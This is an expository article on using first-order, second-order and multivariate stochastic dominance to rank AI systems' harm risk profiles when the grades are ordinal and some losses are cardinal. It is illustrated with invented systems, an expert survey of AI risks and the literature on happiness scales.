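# Ranking AI systems by stochastic dominance when their harms are measured on mixed ordinal and cardinal scales

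## Risk profiles, measurement scales and why averaging grades can mislead

Stochastic dominance ranks risky options without first settling exactly how good or bad each outcome is. One option ranks above another only if it does at least as well under every admissible way of valuing the outcomes. Economists use it to compare investments and income distributions, where the outcomes are sums of money. Generalised stochastic dominance extends this to outcomes that combine several measurements, some of them quantities and some only grades. Harms from artificial intelligence often have this mixed form. A faulty system may cost its users a measurable amount of money, and may also interfere with their rights to a degree that an assessor can only grade as minor or serious.

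The ranking compares two risk profiles. A risk profile is the probability distribution of the outcomes that a system produces in a stated use. The definition includes the use because the same language model may be nearly harmless when it drafts advertisements and dangerous when it advises on drug doses. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk profile records both without yet combining them.

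Take three invented systems that do the same job. Assessors sort the result of each use into one of four grades of harm.

| System | None | Minor | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .07 | .02 | .01 |
| B | .88 | .08 | .03 | .01 |
| C | .93 | .02 | .03 | .02 |

B looks similar to A but slightly worse. A and C are harder to compare. C goes wrong less often, in 7 uses out of 100 compared with 10 for A, but 5 of its 7 failures are serious or grave, compared with 3 of A's 10. The obvious way to compare them is to give each grade a number and take the average.

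### What a scale permits

Whether that average means anything depends on the scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale only the order of the values has meaning, so any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. The usual example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, is the Mohs scale of hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. The gap between 3 and 4 carries no information about how much harder one mineral is than the other, so the squares of the ten numbers would work equally well.

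On a cardinal scale, one can also compare differences. The only permitted relabellings multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Counts of dollars or people more than meet this standard. Stevens placed counting among the ratio scales, which also fix the zero point.

In *On Measurement Scales* (2022), the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi sets out the rule that a conclusion follows from measurements only if it stays true under every relabelling permitted for that type of scale. Comparisons of averages pass this test on a cardinal scale, because replacing every value x with p + qx, where q is positive, changes every average in the same way and preserves their order. On an ordinal scale, a permitted relabelling can change the order of the averages.

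### The same systems under three scorings

Each of the three rows below numbers the four grades in the right order, so an ordinal scale permits all three numberings. A lower average means less harm.

| Scores for none, minor, serious, grave | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 2.32 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

A and C tie when the scores are evenly spaced. C does much worse than A when the scores rise steeply, and better than A with the last set. The ranking changes only because the scores do, since the evidence about both systems is the same in every row.

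A little algebra locates the trouble. Give "none" the score 0 and write m, s and g for the scores of minor, serious and grave, with 0 < m < s < g. C's average minus A's is then

−0.05m + 0.01s + 0.01g,

so C is worse than A exactly when s + g is greater than 5m. The scores 1, 2 and 3 happen to satisfy s + g = 5m, and the tie at 0.14 is nothing more than that. How bad a minor harm is in comparison with a serious or a grave one decides the whole question, and this is just what an ordinal scale leaves open. The corresponding difference between B and A is 0.01m + 0.01s, which is positive for any scores in the right order. A beats B on every scoring because B is at least as likely as A to reach each grade or something worse.

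Relabelling the grades does not change which outcome is the median or any other percentile, and Stevens listed these statistics as proper for ordinal scales. But they are of limited help in ranking the three systems. The median outcome of all three is "none", since each is harmless most of the time. At higher percentiles, the ranking of A and C depends on the percentile chosen. At the 92nd, A produces a minor harm and C none, while at the 96th, A still produces a minor harm and C a serious one.

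Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and he attributed the error in such averages to unequal steps between successive values. How misleading an average of harm grades is therefore depends largely on how unequal the steps between grades are.

### Expected severity in a survey of experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in a project based at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. For each risk within their competence, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each answer has the form of a risk profile, though it describes a kind of risk rather than a particular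 system. Saeri and colleagues asked for whole distributions because a single category would have hidden the experts' uncertainty.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, then converts the grades to numbers. It scores the levels from 1 to 5 and plots each risk's weighted average, called "expected severity", on one axis. The other axis shows the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. In the worked example, the five levels have chances of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, which give an expected severity of 2.55 and a combined chance of 50 per cent. Expected severity is meaningful only if the steps between levels are equal, whereas the combined chance depends only on the levels being in order.

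Averaging treats the steps between adjacent grades as equal, which is hard to believe given the survey's own definitions. Moving one percentage point from negligible to minor raises the average by 0.01, and so does moving one from severe to catastrophic. For financial loss, the lower step goes from under $10,000 to at most $1 million, while the upper step goes from at most $10 billion to at least $100 billion. For physical harm, the lower step goes from minor injuries to more serious but nonfatal ones, and the upper step goes from up to a million deaths to more than a million.

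At the top of the list, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics all have a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 21.5, 21.0 and 16.6 per cent respectively. Power centralisation has a slightly lower mean severity, 3.47, but its estimated chance of catastrophe was 18.0 per cent. If each level were scored by the smallest financial loss that qualifies for it, $100 million for severe and $100 billion for catastrophic, each percentage point of catastrophe would add $1 billion to the average, while all the lower levels together could add at most $100 million. The tie would break, and power centralisation would overtake competitive dynamics. The confidence intervals for those two chances overlap almost entirely, so this is no evidence that either risk is greater, but it shows that the published order of their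 averages depends on the scoring as well as on what the experts believed.

Dollars are no better as a universal score, because the global collapse of democracy would count as the same $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at its level. MIT FutureTech also instructed experts to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible, so a disaster that kills many people scores the same whether or not it also destroys their rights. The team has published its data, though, so anyone who distrusts the averages can check the distributions.

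### The quarrel over happiness scales

Economists have argued for years about the same step in happiness research, where surveys ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, start from the known result that if only the order of the answers has meaning, one can rank two groups by average happiness only when one group is at least as likely as the other to reach every level or better. They add that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are.

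In one of their examples, 20 per cent of the first group are very happy, 60 per cent pretty happy and 20 per cent not too happy, while the shares in the second group are 28, 53 and 19. The second group looks happier at every cut-off. But if happiness is normally distributed in each group, the second group has both a higher mean and a wider spread, and its unhappiest members are worse off than the unhappiest of the first. Stretching the bottom of the scale far enough then reverses the order of the averages. This reversal depends on the assumption of normality, but the warning still applies to graded harms. A and B both cause grave harm in 1 use out of 100, and the grades don't show whether B's grave cases are milder than A's.

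In the journal version, *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research by transforming the scales in ways they considered plausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, re-ran 1,601 regressions from 72 papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the results can change sign if any order-preserving relabelling is allowed. They also ran experiments on how people use such scales, and found that the steps depart only mildly from equal size. Within the limits those experiments suggest, about 20 per cent of the results can change sign. The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their signs, and the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary tenfold even within those limits.

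This is a fair defence of averaging answers about happiness, at least where only the direction of an effect matters. It is much weaker for harm. People rating their own life satisfaction may well space the options evenly, but the levels in the MIT survey rise by factors of a hundred or more for financial loss and property damage, which are measured in dollars.

Assessors may know more than the order of the grades without knowing every difference between them. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the usual classification of scales ignores such partial knowledge. For example, a researcher may know that no step is three times as large as any other without knowing that the steps are equal, and this rules out some relabellings. Partial knowledge would also settle the comparison of A and C if assessors agreed that each step up in harm is at least as large as the step below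 it. Then s is at least 2m and g is at least 3m, so s + g is at least 5m and A never does worse than C.

### Counts beside grades

So far each outcome has had a single grade, but real harms come with several measurements of different kinds. The MIT survey defined its levels in ten columns. Financial loss and property damage are measured in dollars and physical harm largely in deaths, but discrimination has no unit and runs from "clear to systemic" through "widespread to institutionalized". The privacy column begins with the number of people whose data leaked and ends with a description, a total surveillance state. Dollar losses can be added, so two losses of $1 million make a loss of $2 million, but no one has a unit for interference with a right that would let two minor interferences add up to a serious one.

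Evaluations of AI-generated text also mix ordinal and cardinal scales. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) points out that computed measures, such as the variety of words in a text, are usually cardinal, while human ratings are only ordinal. The share of papers on text generation that used both computed measures and human ratings rose from 39.5 per cent in 2022 to 45.2 per cent in 2024.

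An evaluator could put every harm on one kind of scale, but converting dollar losses to grades discards information, since losses of $2 million and $90 million both become "substantial". Converting grades to numbers instead adds information that the grades don't contain, as the three scorings of A and C did.

### Rankings that leave gaps

The remaining option is to accept a ranking that sometimes gives no answer. Suppose one system loses $2 million and causes a minor interference with rights, while another loses $1 million and causes a serious one. Each is better in one respect, so they cannot be ranked without a rate of exchange between money and rights. Such a ranking is called a preorder. It need not rank every pair, but it must be reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good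 as Z). Two options are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

Throughout, one system "dominates" another if it is at least as good, meaning no more harmful, in the order under discussion. Every system therefore dominates itself, and two systems that dominate each other are tied. One system strictly dominates another if it dominates the other and the other does not dominate it.

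Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recounts the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

A and C behave in the same way. If A improves slightly, so that one more use in 100 is harmless and one fewer causes minor harm, evenly spaced scores no longer give a tie. The improved A has the lower average, 0.13 to C's 0.14. With scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4, C still has the lower average, 0.21 to 0.22, and with 0, 1, 10 and 100, C's average is still much higher. The improved A strictly dominates the old one but remains incomparable with C. Philosophers dispute whether the value of two careers can be incomparable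 in itself, whereas A and C are incomparable because we don't know how far apart the grades lie. More information could make them comparable.

Someone who has to buy or license one of these systems can rule out B without assigning a number to any harm. They must still choose between A and C, but the grades alone don't determine which is better. Which rankings stay the same under every relabelling that the scales permit, and are they enough to choose a system?

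## Dominance on a single scale: first order, second order and expectation

Economists and statisticians have three standard methods for ranking risk profiles whose outcomes lie on a single scale. The methods differ in how many ways of valuing the outcomes must agree before one profile ranks above another.

Let X and Y be two risk profiles. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility E u(X) is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities in X. Now choose a class U of utility functions. Then

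X dominates Y if E u(X) ≥ E u(Y) for every u in U.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2023) use this schema in *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement*, where U contains every scale that fits the available information about the outcomes. The result is a preorder for any U, because each u gives a reflexive and transitive ranking, and the intersection of such rankings is also reflexive and transitive. X and Y are incomparable when one function in U ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X.

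| Order | Utility functions that must agree | What the scale must supply |
|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | All that respect the order of outcomes | The order of outcomes |
| Second-order dominance | All that are increasing and risk-averse | The order and the sizes of differences |
| Expectation order | One, fixed in advance | The exact relative value of every outcome |

Shrinking U can add rankings but never reverse existing ones, because it only removes functions that might have disagreed. But a smaller class also assumes more, because removing a function rules out one way of valuing the outcomes. When only one function remains, no disagreement is possible, so the ranking is complete. Jansen and colleagues regard the expectation order as the right one when the probabilities and a cardinal scale are both available. The larger classes are for evaluators who don't have such a scale.

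A higher harm score is worse, so negating the score gives a utility, and a lower average harm is a higher expected utility. Each of the three scorings therefore gave an expectation order over systems A, B and C, and these orders differed in how they ranked A and C.

### First order: comparing chances at every threshold

First-order dominance requires infinitely many utility functions to give the same ranking, but when there are only a few grades, a few comparisons are enough to check it. For each grade above "none", the check compares the systems' probabilities of harm at that grade or worse.

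| System | At least minor | At least serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .03 | .01 |
| B | .12 | .04 | .01 |
| C | .07 | .05 | .02 |

One system first-order dominates another exactly when its chance is no higher in any column. A strictly dominates B because its chances are lower in the first two columns and the same in the third. C is incomparable with both A and B because it is less likely than either to cause any harm at all but more likely to cause serious or grave harm. A buyer who could choose only between B and C would therefore have no first-order reason to reject either.

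The proof treats a harm score as a staircase. Score "none" as 0 and the other grades as m, s and g, in increasing order. Every use that causes at least minor harm climbs the first step, of height m. Every use that causes at least serious harm also climbs the second, of height s − m, and every grave use climbs the third, of height g − s. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the three chances in a system's row, its average score is

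m·P₁ + (s − m)·P₂ + (g − s)·P₃.

The steps all have positive height, so if one system's chances are no higher than another's in any column, none of its three terms is larger and its average is no higher, whatever the scores. Suppose its chance is higher in one column. If that column's step has a height of 1 and the other steps are tiny enough, each system's average is almost equal to its chance in that column. The first system then has the higher average, so it does not dominate.

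Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2021), in *Ranking distributions of an ordinal variable*, give the same decomposition into steps for any number of grades. They add a third description of first-order dominance, which holds exactly when a series of one-grade improvements turns the dominated distribution into the dominant one. In 100 uses of B, lowering one serious harm to minor and two minor harms to none gives A. No such series leads from C to A, because A has fewer harmless uses, or from A to C, because C has more uses with grave harm.

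The threshold test also works for a continuous quantity such as money, with a threshold at every amount. Light (2024) proves this in the lecture notes *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* by approximating an increasing function with finer and finer step functions. On a number line, the test compares the distribution functions of two risk profiles, where F(x) is the probability of an outcome of at most x. When higher values are better, X first-order dominates Y if F for X is nowhere above F for Y.

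Relabelling the grades doesn't change any number in the threshold table, because the chances depend only on the order of the grades. A first-order verdict therefore holds on any ordinal scale. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) states this for every nondecreasing transformation, including those that merge neighbouring grades. For example, A would still dominate B if assessors combined "serious" and "grave".

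Merging grades makes dominance easier to find, so it can also produce a ranking that the finer grades do not support. On the same evidence, C would dominate A if assessors recorded only whether a use was harmless, but A would dominate C if they combined "none" and "minor".

### Second order: adding an aversion to risk

When outcomes are sums of money, first-order dominance ignores the sizes of the differences between them. Suppose one option pays 2 for certain and another pays 1 or 3 with equal chances. The sure option is more likely to pay at least 2, and the gamble is more likely to pay at least 3, so first-order dominance cannot rank them. Both pay 2 on average, but a cautious person would prefer the sure option.

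Second-order dominance builds in this caution by admitting only utility functions that are increasing and concave, which means that each further unit of benefit adds no more utility than the unit before it. Economists call a person with a concave utility function risk-averse. For any such function, the step from 1 to 2 is worth at least as much as the step from 2 to 3:

u(2) − u(1) ≥ u(3) − u(2), and so u(2) ≥ ½u(1) + ½u(3).

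The sure 2 second-order dominates the gamble.

The general test compares areas under the distribution functions. Caballé and Esteban (2002), in *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion*, state it as a well-known result: X second-order dominates Y exactly when, for every value t, the area under X's distribution function up to t is no larger than the area under Y's. In symbols,

∫ F_X(x) dx ≤ ∫ F_Y(x) dx, with both integrals running up to t, for every t.

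The area up to t equals the expected shortfall below t, which is the average of max(t − X, 0). It measures how far the outcome X falls short of a target t on average. With a target of 2, the sure option has an expected shortfall of 0 and the gamble has one of ½. With a target of 3, both have an expected shortfall of 1. At every target, the sure option's expected shortfall is no larger than the gamble's.

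Shortfalls do the job here that steps did in the first-order proof. On the values 1, 2 and 3, any increasing concave u can be written as

u(x) = u(3) − a·max(3 − x, 0) − b·max(2 − x, 0),

where a is u(3) − u(2) and b is the amount by which the lower step, u(2) − u(1), exceeds the upper one. Neither a nor b is negative, because u is increasing and concave. An option with no larger expected shortfall at either target therefore has at least as high an expected utility.

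Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, explain what this order measures when two options have the same average. They prove that three descriptions of the riskier option are equivalent: every risk-averse person prefers the other option, the riskier one has the same distribution as the other plus noise that averages zero, and the riskier distribution results from moving probability in the other from the centre to the tails without changing the average. Having a larger variance is not equivalent to these, because variance ranks every pair of options with the same average, including pairs on which risk-averse people disagree.

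Harms are losses, so the test has to start from the other end of the scale. For every amount t, the test compares the systems' expected excess over t, which is the average of max(L − t, 0), where L is the loss. A system dominates another if its expected excess is no larger at any t. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) identifies this as the stop-loss order of actuarial science. It also gives the order's name in risk theory, the risk-seeking rule, which can mislead readers thinking about harms. A utility function that curves upward in gains describes someone who likes risk, but a harm score that curves upward in losses means that each further dollar lost is at least as bad as the one before.

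Second-order dominance, in either form, does not cover everyone's preferences. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (Azmoodeh and Hür, 2023) mentions people who buy insurance and also gamble. Their utility functions are concave in some places and not in others, so they may disagree with a second-order ranking.

### Why second order needs a cardinal scale

The sure 2 dominates the gamble only if the distance from 1 to 2 is at least as large as the distance from 2 to 3. If 1, 2 and 3 are only ranks, we can relabel them 1, 2 and 10 without changing their order. The gamble then averages 5.5, while the sure option still gives 2. A person whose utility equals the number on the label is risk-neutral, which counts as a limiting case of risk aversion, and now prefers the gamble. Someone cautious enough still prefers the sure option, so the two are now incomparable.

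For harms, the relabelling has to stretch the lower step instead to break the dominance. A sure harm of 2 dominates an even chance of 1 or 3. Relabelling the three levels as 1, 9 and 10 makes the sure harm 9 and the gamble's average 5.5, so the sure harm no longer dominates.

The same thing happens with A and C. If we number the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 and treat the numbers as cardinal, the expected excess over 0 is 0.14 for both systems. Over 1 it is 0.04 for A and 0.07 for C, and over 2 it is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for C. The expected excess is linear between these points, so these comparisons are enough to show that A second-order dominates C. With the equally permissible scores 0, 2, 3 and 4, the expected excess over 0 becomes 0.24 for A and 0.21 for C, so A no longer dominates C.

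Caballé and Esteban point out that a second-order ranking survives any relabelling that applies an increasing concave transformation to both options. For example, the sure 2 still dominates if the labels become 1, 2 and 2.5, because this shrinks the upper step. But they also show that when neither distribution second-order dominates the other, a transformation with enough curvature can make the one that does better at the bad end of the scale dominant. An ordinal scale permits all such transformations, so an evaluator could obtain a second-order ranking of almost any pair just by choosing the labels.

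Of the three orders, only first-order dominance is always preserved when a purely ordinal scale is relabelled in an order-preserving way. If X second-order dominates Y under every such relabelling, then X also has at least as high an average as Y under every relabelling, because the utility functions that define second-order dominance include the risk-neutral one. Every increasing utility function is a relabelling, so X first-order dominates Y. The same conclusion follows if X ranks at least as high as Y by expectation under every relabelling.

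Other orders can stay the same under relabelling if they add a value judgement. Gravel and colleagues propose one such order, H-dominance, named after the economist Peter Hammond. It assumes that moving up one step from a bad grade is worth at least as much as moving from that next grade all the way to the best. For the four grades of harm, this makes serious harm at least twice as bad as minor harm, and grave harm at least twice as bad as serious harm. Then s is at least 2m and g is at least 4m, so s + g always exceeds 5m. Above 5m, C's average is worse than A's, so A ranks above C. Relabelling the grades doesn't change this, because the assumption is about how bad they are, whatever their labels.

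The assumption depends on how many grades there are. B and C remain incomparable under H-dominance, since C's average minus B's is −0.06m + 0.01g, which can have either sign when g may be as low as 4m. If an unused grade is inserted between each neighbouring pair, each original grade must be at least four times as bad as the one below it. Then g is at least 16m and B ranks above C, although the evidence about the systems hasn't changed. Gravel and colleagues prove that as the grades become finer, H-dominance approaches a complete ranking based on the chance of the worst grade, with the next grade used only to break ties. This may be a defensible attitude to harm, but it assumes much more than the order of the grades.

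### How demanding first-order dominance is

First-order dominance uses only the order of the harm levels, which is all an ordinal scale provides, so it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. As Azmoodeh and Hür note, a single violation at any threshold blocks it, however small the violation and however large the advantage at the other thresholds.

Normal distributions are an extreme case. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024), in *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport*, observe that first-order dominance ranks two of them only if their variances are exactly equal, even if one mean is orders of magnitude larger than the other. Bond and Lang prove a more general version, which covers any continuous, unbounded family whose members differ only in a centre m and a spread s. Two distribution functions from such a family meet where the value x lies the same number of spreads from both centres:

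(x − m₁)/s₁ = (x − m₂)/s₂, which gives x = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂).

If the spreads differ, this point always exists, and the two functions cross there.

Suppose that the yearly cost of one system is normally distributed with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $1 million. The cost of a second system is also normally distributed, with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $2 million. The distribution functions cross at a cost of minus $80 million, or a gain of $80 million. The second system is more likely to produce a gain larger than this, so the first does not first-order dominate it. The crossing is 90 of its own standard deviations below each system's mean, and each has less than one chance in 10^1,700 of reaching it.

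Second-order dominance does rank this pair, and it favors the first system. The second system's cost has the same distribution as the first system's plus $90 million and some independent noise, and no risk-averse person wants either addition. But if the two standard deviations are swapped, the crossing moves to a cost of $190 million. The system that is cheaper on average is then more likely to exceed any given cost above that point, and neither order ranks the pair.

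Real costs have limits, so a crossing 90 standard deviations out has no practical importance. Economists have proposed approximate forms of dominance that disregard such violations. The crossing between A and C does matter, because a buyer would worry about C's additional serious and grave harms. A rule that ignores small violations has to distinguish these cases, and probability alone may not be enough when the rare outcomes are also the worst.

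Grades can also hide a crossing, as in the happiness surveys, and the crossing can reverse the order of the averages even without stretching the scale. In another example from Bond and Lang, 20 per cent of one group are very happy, 25 per cent pretty happy and 55 per cent not too happy, while the shares in the other group are 15, 30 and 55 per cent. The first group dominates on the three grades. But if happiness is normally distributed within each group, with the same cut-offs of 0 and 1 for both, the first group has a wider spread and a lower average, −0.18 against −0.14.

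## First-order dominance over several harms at once

Any two outcomes can be ranked on a single scale, but not always when one use of a system can do several kinds of harm. We represent each outcome as a vector with one entry for each kind of harm, and count one outcome as at least as good as another only if it is no worse on every dimension. An outcome that costs less money but interferes more seriously with rights is therefore incomparable with one that does the reverse. This order ignores the sizes of the differences, so for now we treat money as an ordinal scale too.

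With several harms, one system still first-order dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the order of outcomes, but these functions can differ in many more ways. Martin Range and Østerdal (2019) point out in *First-order Dominance* that the order requires no assumptions about which dimension matters most or whether two harms make each other worse. The obvious extension of the threshold test to several harms gives wrong answers.

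### Three definitions

Philosophers have applied first-order dominance to outcomes that no single number can represent. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell argues that the usual definition fails for such outcomes and compares it with two others.

| Definition | X dominates Y if |
|---|---|
| Naive | for every outcome x, X is at least as likely as Y to turn out at least as well as x |
| Setwise | for every upper set, X is at least as likely as Y to land in it |
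| Coupling | in some coupling of X and Y, the outcome of X is at least as good as the outcome of Y in every pair |

A set of outcomes is an upper set if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. *Detecting stochastic dominance for poset-valued random variables* (Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin, 2017) explains the idea with poverty research. If only income matters, a poverty line separates the poor from the non-poor. If health and education matter too, no single line does this, but anyone at least as well off in every respect as a non-poor person must also count as non-poor. Each upper set is one choice of who counts as non-poor that follows this rule.

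For harms, each upper set is a consistent standard of what is acceptable, and X setwise dominates Y if, for each such standard, X is at least as likely as Y to meet it. The naive definition uses only standards of the form "at least as good as x", where x is a single outcome.

A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs the outcomes of two risk profiles while keeping each profile unchanged. Russell introduces the idea with gambles on a card. One gamble wins a scooter if the card is red, and another wins it if the card is a club. The red gamble does worse when a club comes up. But a gamble on diamonds has the same chance of winning as the gamble on clubs, and the red gamble does at least as well as the diamonds gamble on every card. The coupling definition permits this kind of rearrangement and relies on the view, which some philosophers reject, that only the probabilities of the outcomes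 matter.

### Two systems that the naive test misranks

In Russell's first counterexample, a writer who wants good coffee and a calm room must choose between two cafés. The same probabilities could also describe two AI systems that can fail on privacy, safety or both.

| Outcome | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only privacy fails | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only safety fails | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both fail | 1/3 | 0 |

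The naive test uses each of the four outcomes as a threshold and compares the systems' chances of doing at least that well. P is more likely than Q to keep both privacy and safety intact. The outcomes at least as good as "only privacy fails" are those in which safety is intact, and their total probability is 2/3 under either system. The same is true for "only safety fails" and the outcomes in which privacy is intact. Every outcome is at least as good as a double failure, so both systems meet that threshold with probability 1. P does better at one threshold and equally well at the other three, so the naive test ranks it strictly above Q.

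But only P risks the double failure, which occurs in a third of its uses. The naive test misses this because it leaves out the upper set "at least one intact", which has no single lowest outcome since the two single failures are incomparable with each other. Q's outcome is always in this set, while P's is in it with probability 2/3, so P does not dominate Q. Q does not dominate P either, because P is more likely to keep both intact, so the two systems are incomparable.

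Scores for the harms show what the disagreement is about. Let a be the harm when only privacy fails, b the harm when only safety fails and d the harm when both fail. P's average harm is d/3 and Q's is (a + b)/3, so P is worse exactly when

d > a + b.

The order of outcomes requires d to be at least as large as both a and b, but d can be larger or smaller than their sum. If a and b are both 1 and d is 10, P averages 3.33 and Q averages 0.67. If d is 1.5 instead, P's average falls to 0.5, which is below Q's, so P is the better system.

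Either case is possible. If a system leaks someone's address and also fails to flag a threat against them, the two failures together may lead to an attack that neither would have caused alone. But a double failure may harm one person where two single failures would have harmed two. Russell likewise judges the café that corresponds to P to be worse, provided that getting neither good is bad enough. Naive dominance would rule out this verdict however bad getting neither good was.

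A natural repair is to add the mirror image of the naive test, which compares the chances of an outcome at least as bad as each x. That would catch P's double failures, and with two grades on each of two dimensions, the two tests together are equivalent to the setwise one. With three grades they are not. Suppose that systems R and S each have three equally likely outcomes:

| System | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
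|---|---|---|---|
| R | No harm | Minor privacy harm, serious safety harm | Serious privacy harm, minor safety harm |
| S | Minor harm on both | Serious privacy harm, no safety harm | Serious harm on both |

R passes the naive test and its mirror image at all nine combinations of grades. But a regulator might accept an outcome if it involves no safety harm, or at most minor harm on both dimensions. The outcomes that meet this standard form an upper set. R meets the standard only in the third of its uses where it does no harm at all, while S meets it in two thirds of its uses. R therefore doesn't dominate S.

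### Why the dimensions cannot be tested one by one

P and Q each have a 1/3 chance of a privacy failure and a 1/3 chance of a safety failure. They differ only in whether the failures happen together. Statisticians call the distribution on one dimension, ignoring the others, a marginal. P and Q have the same marginals, so no test that examines privacy and safety separately can distinguish them.

The same thing happens without any special relation between the two kinds of failure. In one example, two ordinal dimensions each have grades 1 and 2, where 2 is worse. System M produces (1,1) or (2,2) with equal probability, and system N produces all four pairs with equal probability. Apart from the empty set and the set of all outcomes, there are four upper sets.

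| Upper set | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Both grades are 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The first grade is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The second grade is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one grade is 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The two middle rows are the marginals, which are the same for M and N. The systems differ on the upper sets {(1,1)}, which favors M, and {(1,1), (1,2), (2,1)}, which favors N. M and N are therefore incomparable, although testing each dimension separately would show a tie.

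A system can do at least as well as another on each dimension separately without dominating it. Martin Range and Østerdal give an example with two distributions, f and h, over two dimensions with levels from 1 to 3, where 3 is best. On the first dimension, the chance of reaching at least level 2 is .70 for f and .57 for h, and the chance of reaching level 3 is .30 for both. On the second, the chance of reaching at least level 2 is .77 for f and .73 for h, and the chance of reaching level 3 is .50 for f and .38 for h. But the chance of reaching level 3 on both dimensions at once is .15 for f and .18 for h, so someone who cares only about that outcome would choose h.

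An evaluator who tests each dimension separately is assuming that harms add up, which the order of outcomes does not imply. Separate tests are enough when every admissible utility function is the sum of one score for privacy and another for safety. The expected value of such a function depends only on the marginals, so all such functions rank one system at least as high as the other exactly when it dominates on each dimension. For P and Q, adding up means that d equals a + b, and the two systems tie.

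An evaluator who publishes only the separate rates of privacy and safety failures has not published enough to compare P with Q, because the comparison also requires knowing which failures occurred in the same use. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection to comparisons of language models that combine several metrics into one number before testing for dominance. It instead uses optimal transport to test the joint distribution.

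### Pairing outcomes

Russell proves that the setwise and coupling definitions are equivalent for all discrete distributions, meaning those that put all their probability on a finite or countable set of outcomes. The link between upper sets and couplings is known as Strassen's theorem. In *Couplings and Matchings*, Koperberg (2022) derives the finite case from Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result about matching the members of two groups of equal size. Suppose each member of the first group accepts some members of the second. Then everyone can have a different acceptable partner exactly when any k members of the first group accept at least k members of the second between them.

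To apply this, suppose X passes the setwise test against Y and all the probabilities are whole percentages, so that 100 uses can represent each system. The aim is to pair each use of Y with its own use of X, one whose outcome is at least as good.

1. Choose any k uses of Y, and let U be the set of outcomes at least as good as one of theirs. U is an upper set.
2. The chosen uses all lie in U, so Y has at least k uses there.
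3. X passes the setwise test, so it also has at least k uses in U, and each of these is an acceptable partner for one of the chosen uses.

Hall's condition therefore holds, so a complete pairing exists. Other fractions require a different number of uses, and irrational probabilities require a limiting argument. Conversely, if X's outcome is at least as good as Y's in every pair, then X's outcome is in an upper set whenever Y's is, so X's outcome is at least as likely to be in that set.

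The pairing fails for R and S. When S does minor harm on both dimensions, its partner must be a use of R that does no more than minor harm on either, and only R's harmless uses qualify. When S does serious privacy harm but no safety harm, its partner must also do no safety harm, and again only R's harmless uses qualify. These two cases make up two thirds of S's uses, but only one third of R's uses are harmless, so there are not enough partners.

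Koperberg also proves a version for incomplete pairings. It implies a formula for the smallest possible share of pairs in which X's outcome is not at least as good as Y's. This share equals the largest amount by which X's chance of landing in an upper set falls short of Y's. For P against Q it is 1/3, because P's double failures are not at least as good as any of Q's outcomes. It is 1/4 both for M against N and for N against M.

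The setwise test also agrees with the definition in terms of utility functions. Light proves this for vectors of numbers and remarks that the proof extends easily to other partial orders. The staircase argument for grades carries over, because if a utility function respects the order of the outcomes, those whose utility reaches any given level form an upper set. Conversely, if one system is less likely than another to produce an outcome in some upper set, it has lower expected utility under the function that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside.

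For finitely many outcomes, Martin Range and Østerdal add another equivalent condition, that moving probability from better outcomes to worse ones can turn the dominating profile into the dominated one. These moves reverse the one-grade improvements that turned B into A and extend them to several harms. In their example, eight such moves turn f into a third distribution, g, so f dominates g.

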